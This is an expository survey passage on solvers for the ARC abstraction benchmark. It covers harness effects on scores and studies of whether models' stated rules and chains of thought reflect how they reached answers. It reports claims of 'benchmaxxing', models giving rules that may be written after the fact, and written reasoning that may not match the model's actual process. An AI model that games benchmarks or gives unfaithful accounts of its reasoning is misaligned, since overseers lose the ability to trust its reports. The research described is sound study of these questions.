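A solver that writes programs can run each one on the examples before answering and discard those that fail, as "turn the grid upside down" does on Example 2. People can read a surviving program and try it on new grids, such as one with three blocks in a column. A network that predicts the grid directly produces no program to test or read. If its answer lacked the red block, an observer couldn't tell whether it had applied "move every cell to the bottom row" or made a slip.

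A program can pass the examples without containing the intended rule. "Move every coloured cell to the bottom row" passes both examples but loses a block in the test. A person who reads that program can predict the failure.

### Five kinds of solver

| Solver | How it reaches an answer | What people can read |
|---|---|---|
| Search over hand-written operations | Tries sequences of operations until one fits | The program and every intermediate grid |
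| Language model that writes programs | Writes code, runs it on the examples and revises it | The code and its earlier drafts |
| Direct prediction with test-time training | Adjusts a network on the examples, then outputs a grid | The output grid |
| Reasoning model | Writes intermediate text before a grid, program or action | Whatever text the provider reveals |
| Vector-symbolic solver | Searches for programs over objects stored as vectors | The program and the contents of each vector |

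The first kind needs a library of operations such as "rotate", "recolour" and "drop". With 50 operations there are 2,500 possible two-step programs and 125,000 three-step ones, so most searches score the unfinished grids and continue from the best ones. A common score is the share of cells that match the target, but it can mislead because a grid can score well before any useful step has been taken. In Example 2, the unchanged grid already has seven of its nine cells right.

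The library limits what such a search can find. Pendharkar (2026), in *Structural Grid Descriptors Predict Within-Task Solver Success on ARC-AGI*, ran two searches on 800 public puzzles with 28 settings each. Beam search, which keeps several promising grids at every step, reached the target in 7.7% of its runs on the training puzzles and 2.4% on the evaluation puzzles. The other search, which follows one path at a time and backs up when it gets stuck, could not take a first step on 229 of the 400 evaluation puzzles. A larger search budget made no difference, which suggests that the library lacked the operations those puzzles need.

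Better search can do more with hand-written parts. Case and Danger's self-published 2026 paper, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, presents AlexNot, a program with no neural network that produces fully readable reasoning. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 for $0.000035 each. Case and Danger call this score on par with the top three entries of 2025, but those entries were scored on private puzzles, which developers can't study beforehand. Combined with NVARC, the neural solver that won the 2025 competition with 24%, AlexNot reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

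Language models can write programs without a fixed library of operations. The model proposes code, the computer runs it on the examples, and the model revises the code to fix the errors. ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop" because so many entries worked this way. One of them, SOAR, also trains its language model on its own past attempts, and ARC Prize reports that it solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 with no hand-written operations. Like PrAE's rules, the final program is a faithful account of how the output was produced because it computed that output, but it doesn't show why the model thought of that program.

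Test-time training is a direct approach in which a network that has already learned from many other puzzles adjusts its stored values on the puzzle it has to solve. It might hide the output of Example 2 and learn to predict it from Example 1, then do the reverse. Rotating or recolouring all the grids in the same way provides more training examples. Barak and Loewenstein's networks also adjusted themselves to a single puzzle, but they started from random values. Using test-time training, a team called the ARChitects solved 53.5% of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles in 2024. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 stored values and no earlier training, solved 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1, and a small recursive network that repeatedly revises its answer solved about 45%. Any rule such a network has found is spread, unlabelled, across its stored values, so inspecting it would require the probes and interventions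 described earlier.

Most of the recent records on the corpus are held by reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long intermediate text, or chain of thought, before answering. Users may not be able to see this text, and even when they can, it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Objects as vectors

The vector methods that did so well on RAVEN do much worse on ARC. In *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Joffe and Eliasmith (2025) present what they believe to be the first ARC solver to use these methods. It searches for programs that act on objects, and uses vectors to represent the objects, guide the search and learn from few examples.

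Like NVSA, it binds vectors together, but by a different calculation called circular convolution, written $\circledast$. A function $\phi$ turns a position into a vector. If the first number is the column and the second the height above the floor, the test grid becomes

$$s = \text{RED} \circledast \phi(1,3) + \text{BLUE} \circledast \phi(1,2) + \text{GREEN} \circledast \phi(3,1).$$

Binding two positions adds them, so $\phi(a) \circledast \phi(b) = \phi(a+b)$. To drop the red block by one cell, the solver binds it with $\phi(0,-1)$:

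$$\text{RED} \circledast \phi(1,3) \circledast \phi(0,-1) = \text{RED} \circledast \phi(1,2).$$

Unbinding a position from the scene vector shows what is at that position. Once the red and blue blocks have both dropped, unbinding $\phi(1,2)$ from the new scene gives a vector close to RED, with some noise from the other blocks, and the solver replaces it with the nearest known vector. People can also unbind positions at any step to read the intermediate results.

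The solver scored 10.8% on ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles and 3.0% on its evaluation puzzles. On two simpler sets it scored 94.5% and 83.1%, and the second score was higher than GPT-4's. Joffe and Eliasmith think ARC is difficult partly because the solver has to create the answer from scratch and partly because every puzzle is different. Rel-SAR needed only two general formulas to reach 98% on I-RAVEN. A readable representation helps people follow the steps, but it doesn't provide the operations needed to solve an unfamiliar puzzle.

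### What half-finished grids reveal

A search over operations passes through readable grids, which might be used to predict whether the search will succeed. Pendharkar tested whether any of 13 simple properties of the grid halfway through each run separated successful from failed runs on the same puzzle. The properties included the number of objects, the mix of colours, the symmetry, and the number of connected patches. Comparing runs on the same puzzle matters because hard puzzles may have unusual grids, so a property could otherwise seem to predict failure when it only identifies hard puzzles.

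Pendharkar scored each property by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random successful run above a random failed one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For beam search, the mean AUC was 0.885 using the best of the 13 properties for each puzzle, chosen after the fact. Luck explains some of that figure, but shuffling the successes and failures within each puzzle and picking the best property again did not reproduce it. When Pendharkar fixed one property in advance, the number of connected patches, and tested it on 41 held-out puzzles, the AUC was 0.765. Properties chosen on one search also predicted success on the other, with AUCs of 0.747 to 0.762.

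Using the prediction to stop runs that looked likely to fail cut beam search's computation by about a third and kept 98.9% of its solutions.

Although the study included 44,800 runs, only about 35 puzzles for each search had enough successes and failures to compare. Its evidence is also correlational, like that from a probe. The number of patches predicts success, but Pendharkar did not change the patches in a grid to see whether the outcome changed. Success meant reaching the target grid exactly, which doesn't guarantee that the operations would work on another input. Both solvers were ordinary symbolic searches, so the result may not hold for the internal states of a neural network.

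### From 0% to saturation

Language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 between 2020, when GPT-3 scored 0%, and 2024, when GPT-4o scored 5%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Specialised systems did better. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the best score on the private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's competition. They credit program search guided by neural networks and test-time training, among other methods. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-preview scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained this model on the public training puzzles, and released a different version of o3 the following April.

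High scores on ARC-AGI-2 took a little longer. The 2025 competition, which limits computing power, ended that November with a best score of 24%. Without such limits, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6%, and a system by the company Poetiq that used a refinement loop around Gemini 3 Pro reached 54%. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%. The later figures below, in percent, are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

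| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5 | 91.3 | 97.46 |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | 89.0 | 57.5 | 0.42 |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

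Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from near zero to saturation in about six months. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) recalls that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 first at 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra made the largest jump so far, scoring 62.7% without a custom adapter and 99.9% with one.

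### One model, two scores

The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game, passes on its actions, and controls what the model can keep from one action to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations instead of truncating them.

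OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It said that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a similarly important gap.

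| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra scored higher at its lowest setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the improvement from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is still very large. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even bigger harness effect for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%, but that is the toolmaker's figure for its own product.

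So an ARC-AGI-3 score measures a model together with its harness. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it compares all models under the same conditions, and because ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage with notes alone. The other column is more useful for judging what Astra can do in a product, where it remembers its earlier reasoning.

The harness also affects transparency. Under the standard set-up, anything Astra carries from one action to the next must pass through the record of the game and its own notes, and people can read both. ARC Prize found that these notes were a compact shorthand for positions, rules and planned moves. One entry recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. An experimenter could change a coordinate in such a note and see whether the next action changed to match, which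 would be activation patching with readable text. The set-up with the adapter scores higher but leaves less to inspect, because some of that information passes through reasoning that even ARC Prize can't see.

In a third set-up, which let it run programs, Astra also put its model of one game into code. It wrote a maze solver, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. A person can test such programs one by one. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of Astra and its tools, since the human testers had no such tools.

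Cost also complicates comparisons. Willison (2024) notes in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the cheaper o3-preview runs cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. Vahdati and colleagues put the cost per puzzle at $4,500 for o3 and about $12 for GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5% a year later. They attribute most of this drop to running fewer attempts in parallel. A single score can't describe a model that improves by 12 points with 172 times the computing, so ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots every result against its cost. But more effort doesn't always cost more. Astra's best run on the Standard harness was also its cheapest, presumably because a player that understands a game wastes fewer actions.

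### General reasoning, or practice with the format?

When OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on the model as the point when artificial general intelligence arrived. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports several objections. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attributed shifts in OpenAI's published figures to "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests with small changes to get the highest score. ARC Prize says that Astra has made real progress towards generalisation but that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed goals and always respond in the same way to the same action, unlike most problems outside the games.

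There is good evidence that Astra works out how the games behave. It had not seen the hidden games, and random actions would be unlikely to get it through them. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected even a successful system to need far more exploration than a person, and acknowledges that this was wrong.

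It is unclear how much practice this efficiency required. The human testers were new to the games, but a model might have trained on thousands of similar ones, and outsiders can't check unless the developer discloses its training data. Practice on a format may well improve a solver's ability to find new rules within it, but under Chollet's definition, that practice should count against the solver's score. Vahdati and colleagues mention that the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24%.

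A February 2026 paper found that scores fell by a factor of two to three between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 for every type of solver, and concluded that all of them had a fundamental weakness in combining rules. It proposed the next version of the benchmark as a better test, since developers had had no chance to prepare for it. Within five months, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, so the weakness was less fundamental than the paper concluded. But the same model scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small still shows this drop between versions, scoring 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

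The launch scores on ARC-AGI-3 may have been misleadingly low, because the harness kept deleting what the models had worked out. When OpenAI restored GPT-5.6 Sol's memory, its score tripled but was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. The memory loss therefore explains some of the model's failure, but the games were probably hard for it as well.

Astra's improvement could mean that it reasons more generally than earlier models, that OpenAI prepared it for games of this kind, or both. High scores on hidden puzzles show that current systems can find new rules within a familiar format. To test how far this ability extends, testers would need a format that no developer had seen, a harness that preserves each model's memory, and the scores from the first attempt.

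## Does a correct answer show that a model found the intended rule?

An ARC score shows only whether the output grid was right. But most of the leading solvers are now language models, so experimenters can ask them which rule they used. Beger and colleagues did this to test whether models' scores on ARC-style puzzles reflect the ability the puzzles were meant to measure.

Their puzzles come from ConceptARC, which Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues published in 2023. It has the same format as ARC but is easier for people, and each puzzle is based on one of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each. The study counts each test grid as a task, so its 480 tasks cover about 160 rules.

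### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

Beger and colleagues tested three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model tried every task once as text and once as images. The text version showed each grid as rows of digits that stood for colours, such as 0 for black and 1 for blue. In some runs the models could also write and run Python programs. Each answer had to contain a rule in plain English and an output grid. The human answers came from Moskvichev's study, in which people recruited online saw the puzzles as images, drew the output grids and described their rules.

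The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three groups. Intended rules capture the puzzle's concept, unintended rules fit all the examples in some other way, and incorrect rules fail on at least one example.

One team member labelled each rule, a second reviewed the label, and the team discussed the doubtful cases. As a check, four people separately labelled 192 of the rules, and pairs of them agreed on 84.8% on average. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

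$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the raters assigned their labels at random. The mean kappa was 0.70, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about half the rules. These labels are reliable enough for comparing large groups of rules, but a difference of a few percentage points could be due to how the raters labeled the rules.

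### Three rules for one puzzle

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects and keep whatever lies between them. A human participant stated the rule in almost the same words. Claude's rule, to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions, also matched the intended rule.

Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stands for their colour, and remove the first two. The raters classed this rule as unintended rather than incorrect because it fits the examples. The rule from o3 was to delete every object of the smallest size, which is incorrect because it doesn't fit all the examples.

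A made-up version of the puzzle shows how these rules can give the same answer at first and then different ones. Each grid has three objects, with their colour codes in brackets.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top object | 2 cells, red (2) | 4 cells, blue (1) | 5 cells, blue (1) |
| Middle object | 6 cells, blue (1) | 4 cells, cyan (8) | 3 cells, red (2) |
| Bottom object | 2 cells, green (3) | 4 cells, green (3) | 4 cells, green (3) |
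| Claude's rule keeps | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| Gemini's rule keeps | Middle | Middle | Top |
| o3's rule keeps | Middle | Nothing | Top and bottom |

In Example 2, all the objects are the same size, and Gemini's rule works only because cyan happens to have the highest code. A person who sees colours instead of digits could not have come up with it. In the real puzzle, Gemini's rule produced a wrong grid.

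An unintended rule can also produce the right grid. Another puzzle shows a line of colours and asks for the one in the middle. The intended rule, which o3 gave, is to return the middle element of the list. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. If the line is red, yellow, orange (coded as 2, 4, 7), both rules give yellow. If the first two colours trade places (4, 2, 7), the middle colour is red, but Claude's rule still gives yellow. In the study, Claude produced the correct grid, and so did Gemini, which gave a very similar rule.

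### How often the right grid came with another rule

Judged by accuracy alone, o3 did better than the average participant. With text input and a medium amount of reasoning, it got 77.1% of the grids right, compared with 73.0% for people, 66.0% for Gemini and 60.2% for Claude.

The researchers sorted the rules of all three models for the runs in which the models could also use Python. The table gives the percentage of correct grids in those runs and how many of the correct grids came with an unintended rule.

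| | Right grids | Right grids with an unintended rule | Right grids with an incorrect rule | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 27.2 |
| Gemini | 60.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 27.6 |
| Claude | 55.0 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 18.6 |
| People | 73.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 7.3 |

For o3's 77.1% run, without Python, the combined share was higher still, at 31.6%.

The study's percentages can also be turned round, to give the chance that each kind of rule came with a right grid.

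| Stated rule | o3 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 96% | 95% | 77% |
| Unintended | 55% | 54% | 36% |
| Incorrect | 35% | 16% | 24% |

Unintended rules fit every example but failed on the test grid about half the time. Hard puzzles may explain some of this, since they could lead to both unintended rules and wrong grids. But the figures suggest that the intended rules worked better on new cases, and that the raters weren't just penalising unfamiliar wording.

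Some unintended rules would give the right answer on every test in the set. In one puzzle, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude looked for the shape that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This works because the shapes on top hide parts of the bottom one, and Beger and colleagues note that it would also work on the puzzle's other test grids. It would fail if a hollow frame lay on top of a solid square.

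Other cases are more debatable. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to recolour magenta cells that touch a black area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues call this a local substitute for the idea of containment. But "connected to the edge" is close to how a mathematician might define the outside of a shape, and it works for shapes of any size. Gemini may have found a general rule that the designer didn't have in mind, like the solver who shifted shapes one place to the left in the matrix puzzle. The 27% therefore probably overestimates how often o3 relied on shortcuts.

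### The intended rule with the wrong grid

Accuracy fell sharply when the models received the puzzles as images. Without Python, none of them got more than 7% of the grids right, and giving o3 more time to reason didn't help. With Python, o3 could use image-processing software, and its score rose from 5.6% to 29.2%. All the figures below are percentages from runs with Python.

| | Right grid | Intended rule | Answers with a visual error |
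|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 49.1 |
| Gemini | 5.8 | 23.5 | 77.3 |
| Claude | 6.9 | 14.4 | 59.7 |

All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. When o3 stated the intended rule, its grid was wrong about half the time with image input, compared with about 4% of the time with text input. Typical visual errors were getting the size of the grid wrong, putting an object slightly out of place, or matching a colour to the wrong digit. Gemini produced the right grid for about one image puzzle in seventeen but described the intended rule for almost one in four, so its accuracy understates how often it found the rule.

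o3 also stated the intended rule less often when tasks were presented as images (about 40% of tasks) than as text (about 57%). Misreading the examples in the images probably stopped it from finding some rules.

Accuracy can understate competence on text inputs as well. Claude's score rises from 60.2% to 72.5% if answers with extra brackets, commas or other formatting slips count as right. The size of the answer matters too. On counting puzzles, which often need only a short row of cells, o3 scored 80% and people scored 61%. On puzzles about cleaning up a pattern, which require reproducing most of a large grid, o3 scored 46.7% and people scored 89%.

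### Is the failure in seeing or in reasoning?

Bongard problems, which Mikhail Bongard presented in his book *Pattern Recognition* (published in English in 1970), raise the same question. Each problem has two groups of pictures, and the solver has to say what separates them. For example, the pictures on the left might all show a dot inside a shape, and those on the right a dot outside one. The answer is the rule itself, so a solver can't succeed by producing the right picture for the wrong reason. Beger and colleagues cite several studies in which models that take images did badly on these problems, apparently more because they struggled with vision than with reasoning.

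Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate the two. They had a model describe each picture in words, without seeing the others, and then solve the puzzle with the descriptions in front of it. Because the model described one picture at a time, the descriptions could not give away a pattern across pictures. The researchers used three tests:

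- Mini-ARC has small ARC-style grids.
- Bongard-LOGO has computer-drawn puzzles based on Bongard's, in which the solver has to say which group a new picture belongs to.
- ACRE shows which combinations of objects make a board light up, and asks about new combinations.

Descriptions raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO. They also raised the score of a weaker model, LLaVA-1.5, from 22% to 34.5% on ACRE. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, LLaVA-1.5 reached 82.5%, not far below GPT-4o's own 93%. This is the best evidence that vision was the main obstacle, since the weaker model was still doing the reasoning.

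Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on a sample of puzzles and assigned each error to the earliest step that went wrong. They conclude that about 80% of failures came from perception, but their counts for each sample suggest a more complicated picture.

| Test | Puzzles | Input | Errors of seeing | Errors of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | 50 | Pictures only | 39 | 5 |
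| Mini-ARC | 50 | With descriptions | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO | 100 | Pictures only | 32 | 6 |
| Bongard-LOGO | 100 | With descriptions | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE | 50 | Pictures only | 32 | 6 |
| ACRE | 50 | With descriptions | 25 | 7 |

On Bongard-LOGO, descriptions removed 19 perception errors, but the total fell by only 11 because reasoning errors more than doubled. When a model misreads a picture, counting only its first mistake hides whether it would also have reasoned badly. The 80% figure therefore measures how often vision failed first, not how many puzzles a model with perfect vision would solve.

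GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 are also old models that write little or no reasoning before they answer, so making them write descriptions may have improved their reasoning as well as their perception.

### What wrong answers reveal about people and models

*Do Large Language Models Solve ARC Visual Analogies Like People Do?* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2024) compared the mistakes of visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, some as young as three, with those of early language models. Both groups solved 16 very small ARC-style puzzles with one example each. Young children and models often just copied one of the given grids. Older children and adults tended to make conceptual errors, such as moving an object the right way but too far, or forgetting to change its colour. Models rarely made such errors and more often merged the given grids cell by cell. In one case they seem to have subtracted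 colour codes, turning a 6 and a 4 into a 2.

Two of the puzzles had two valid answers, one based on the concept of inside and outside and the other on deleting certain rows or columns. People who solved them chose the inside-outside answer 115 times out of 141. Models chose it one time out of seven. Seven answers are too few to prove much, but the result fits the pattern in ConceptARC.

These models read the puzzles as digits, so their mistakes can't come from misreading an image. But recognising a shape in rows of digits is arguably also a kind of perception, and Wang and colleagues point out that people find an ARC puzzle much harder when it is written this way. So how the experimenter presents the puzzle partly determines whether a failure counts as one of perception or of reasoning.

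People also adopt rules that don't work. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the rules behind 6,261 different wrong grids that people had drawn for ARC puzzles. For each grid, they had a language model propose small edits to a program that solves the puzzle, and kept any edited program that reproduced the wrong grid exactly. They found such a program for about half of people's wrong attempts.

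On ARC's training puzzles, a procedure for finding programs that reproduce people's errors produced programs 19% shorter than the correct ones. When it had to reproduce correct grids instead, it shortened programs by only 5%. About a fifth of the errors it could explain came from programs that fit only some of the examples, often the first ones on the screen. Only 1.7% came from programs that fit every example but gave a different answer on the test.

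LeGris and colleagues report that reasoning models simplify in similar ways, and that how much they simplify depends on how much effort they use. This seems to conflict with Beger and colleagues' examples, some of which are needlessly complicated. To extract one copy of a repeating pattern, o3 wrote a five-step procedure for finding the shortest horizontal and vertical periods. The editing method can't lengthen a program, so it would miss such rules. Of o3's wrong grids on ConceptARC in text, 52% came with an unintended rule that fit every example and 9% with the intended rule. The two studies used different puzzles and methods, but together they hint that people often settle for a simple rule that fits part of the evidence, whereas a reasoning model may keep searching until it finds a rule, however odd, that fits all of it.

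### Does the stated rule explain the grid?

All of this matters only if the models' stated rules relate to their answers. Beger and colleagues checked by hand whether each grid matched its stated rule. Among the cases they could judge in the runs with Python, the grid matched the rule 92–98% of the time for text and 94–97% for images.

A match doesn't prove that the rule produced the grid. The model wrote the rule in its final answer, after its chain of thought. It could therefore have found the grid in some other way and then written a rule to fit it, like the matrix solver who counted common attributes but claimed to have used the sum rule.

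The check must also have been fairly lenient for images. On about a fifth of the image tasks, o3 stated the intended rule and got the grid wrong, but the raters found a mismatch in under 3% of the cases they judged. They presumably accepted grids that showed the right kind of change even if the model had misread the picture.

Wrong answers are better evidence that a model used the rule it stated, because many rules lead to the right grid but few lead to any particular wrong one. When a model states an odd rule and makes exactly the mistake that rule predicts, the rule is unlikely to have been invented afterwards. This must have happened often with o3, since about half of its wrong text answers came with unintended rules and almost all of its grids matched their rules. Some stated rules also mention colour codes, which would add little to an explanation meant only to sound convincing.

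A stronger test would change the puzzle so that the stated and intended rules give different answers. Beger and colleagues did something similar on a large scale. They gave GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, the original ARC puzzles with the ten digits replaced by symbols such as "&" and "@", which have no natural order. The model's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles fell from 77–81% to 63–67% over two runs, and on ARC-AGI-2's from about 23% to 13–17%.

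They conclude that the model had become too closely fitted to the digits and may have been using numerical shortcuts. Rows of punctuation might also be harder for a language model to read. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would keep the format familiar while breaking any rule that depends on particular digits. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols, so most of its score didn't depend on the digits.

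### How fair is the comparison with people?

The human data are incomplete because Moskvichev's team collected rules only for correct grids, and 18.8% of those rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these were unintended or incorrect, the human share would rise from 7% to 26%, just below o3 and Gemini and above Claude. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the gap between humans and models depends on the unclassified rules.

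The same uncertainty affects a stricter score that requires both the right grid and the intended rule. In the text runs with Python, o3 met this standard on 55% of tasks. People met it on between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the unclear rules were intended ones.

People and models also received different input. People saw coloured pictures and had no colour codes to exploit, so they might have used similar shortcuts if given digits. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are disputing others' claim that high scores on the same digits prove humanlike abstraction. That is a fair response to the claim, but it doesn't show that people would do better with the same information.

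When o3 worked from pictures, as people did, 30% of its correct grids still came with unintended or incorrect rules. The digits alone therefore can't explain the difference, but the comparison is only partial because o3 could use Python to turn a picture back into numbers and had to give its answer in digits.

A model's rule can also change from one run to the next. When the researchers ran 48 of the text tasks three times, the rule got the same label in all three runs only 54–56% of the time. Some of that variation may come from the raters, who sometimes labeled the same rule differently. The overall percentages stayed fairly stable, so they describe a model's general tendencies better than its method on any one task. Across all its text runs, o3 stated the intended rule at least once on 86% of the tasks, so it could find many rules that it missed in a single attempt.

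### What newer models do with a rule

Much stronger models have since replaced all three, and no study appears to have repeated the hand-sorting of rules with the newer models. Two later studies, both involving members of the same team, test newer models in ways a computer can score.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the 16 concepts and used it to make 1,600. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids instead of the original three. A model that uses a shortcut might get one grid right by luck but is less likely to get all ten right.

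Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight open-weight language models tested, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%. If it had either fully grasped each puzzle's rule or missed it entirely, both of these figures would have been 63.5%. If its chance of solving each grid had been the same and independent of the others, it would have solved at least one in nearly every puzzle and all ten in about 1%. The actual results lie between these extremes, which suggests that the model often had a rule that covered only some cases, or applied a good rule unreliably.

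Only 37% of Qwen's correct grids came from puzzles in which it got all ten grids right, so anyone who concluded from one correct grid that it could apply the puzzle's rule in general would have been wrong more often than not.

Three examples may not be enough for some solvers to identify a rule. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network called VARC from scratch on the puzzles' examples. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58.3%, more than any of the language models did with three examples.

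Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether models can use a rule for more than filling in a grid. For each of ARC-AGI-1's 400 training puzzles, a model had to do five things:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether new pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that does
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

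GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right output grid for 84–89% of the puzzles, and two open models did so for 63% and 73%. The five models succeeded on all five of the other uses for only 21–58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand, the figure was 1–8%.

Requiring five successes in itself tends to lower scores. A model with an independent 90% chance on each would pass all five only 59% of the time, so the drop from 84–89% doesn't by itself measure how much understanding the models lack. Most of the models also ran with little reasoning effort, and working backwards can be hard even for someone who knows the rule.

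Models often contradicted their own programs, even when those programs were correct. For example, a model might write a correct program and then accept a pair of grids that the program would reject. Each use of the rule took place in a separate conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again every time and may have inferred a different one. Whatever the reason, a correct program was poor evidence of what the model would do the next time it was given the same puzzle.

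## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A model that states a rule alongside its answer may have made up the rule to fit the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so a model can use it to work the answer out, but the text may still have no effect. Researchers have tested whether it does by cutting chains short, editing them, and planting hints to see whether the model mentions the hints.

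### How written steps can do real work

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs its input through all of its layers once. It then adds the new token to the input and runs again.

Consider a calculation with three steps. Start with 7, square it, keep the remainder after dividing by 11, and repeat with the result.

| Step | Square | Remainder after dividing by 11 |
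|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7² = 49 | 5 |
| 2 | 5² = 25 | 3 |
| 3 | 3² = 9 | 9 |

No step can begin until the previous one has finished. Suppose a network has only enough layers for one step. If it has to answer immediately, it gets no further than 5. If it can write first, it writes 5, reads that 5 as part of its next input, writes 3, reads the 3 and writes 9. The network can also read the internal states it computed for earlier tokens, but each layer can read only what the layer below it produced there. In a standard transformer, only the written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first.

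Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A transformer's number of layers limits how many steps it can do one after another, but with a chain, that limit grows with the number of written tokens. They also trained small transformers on four tasks, including repeated squaring. Three of the tasks are thought to need step-by-step work. Networks with only a few layers could solve these with a chain, but without one, the networks had to be very deep or failed altogether. The fourth task, adding numbers and keeping the remainder, can be done in parallel, and a single layer was enough for its simplest version.

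A few written steps may not help a model much. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that written steps add little to what a transformer can compute if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which would mean about ten steps for an input of 1,000 tokens. They add more if their number grows in proportion to the input's length.

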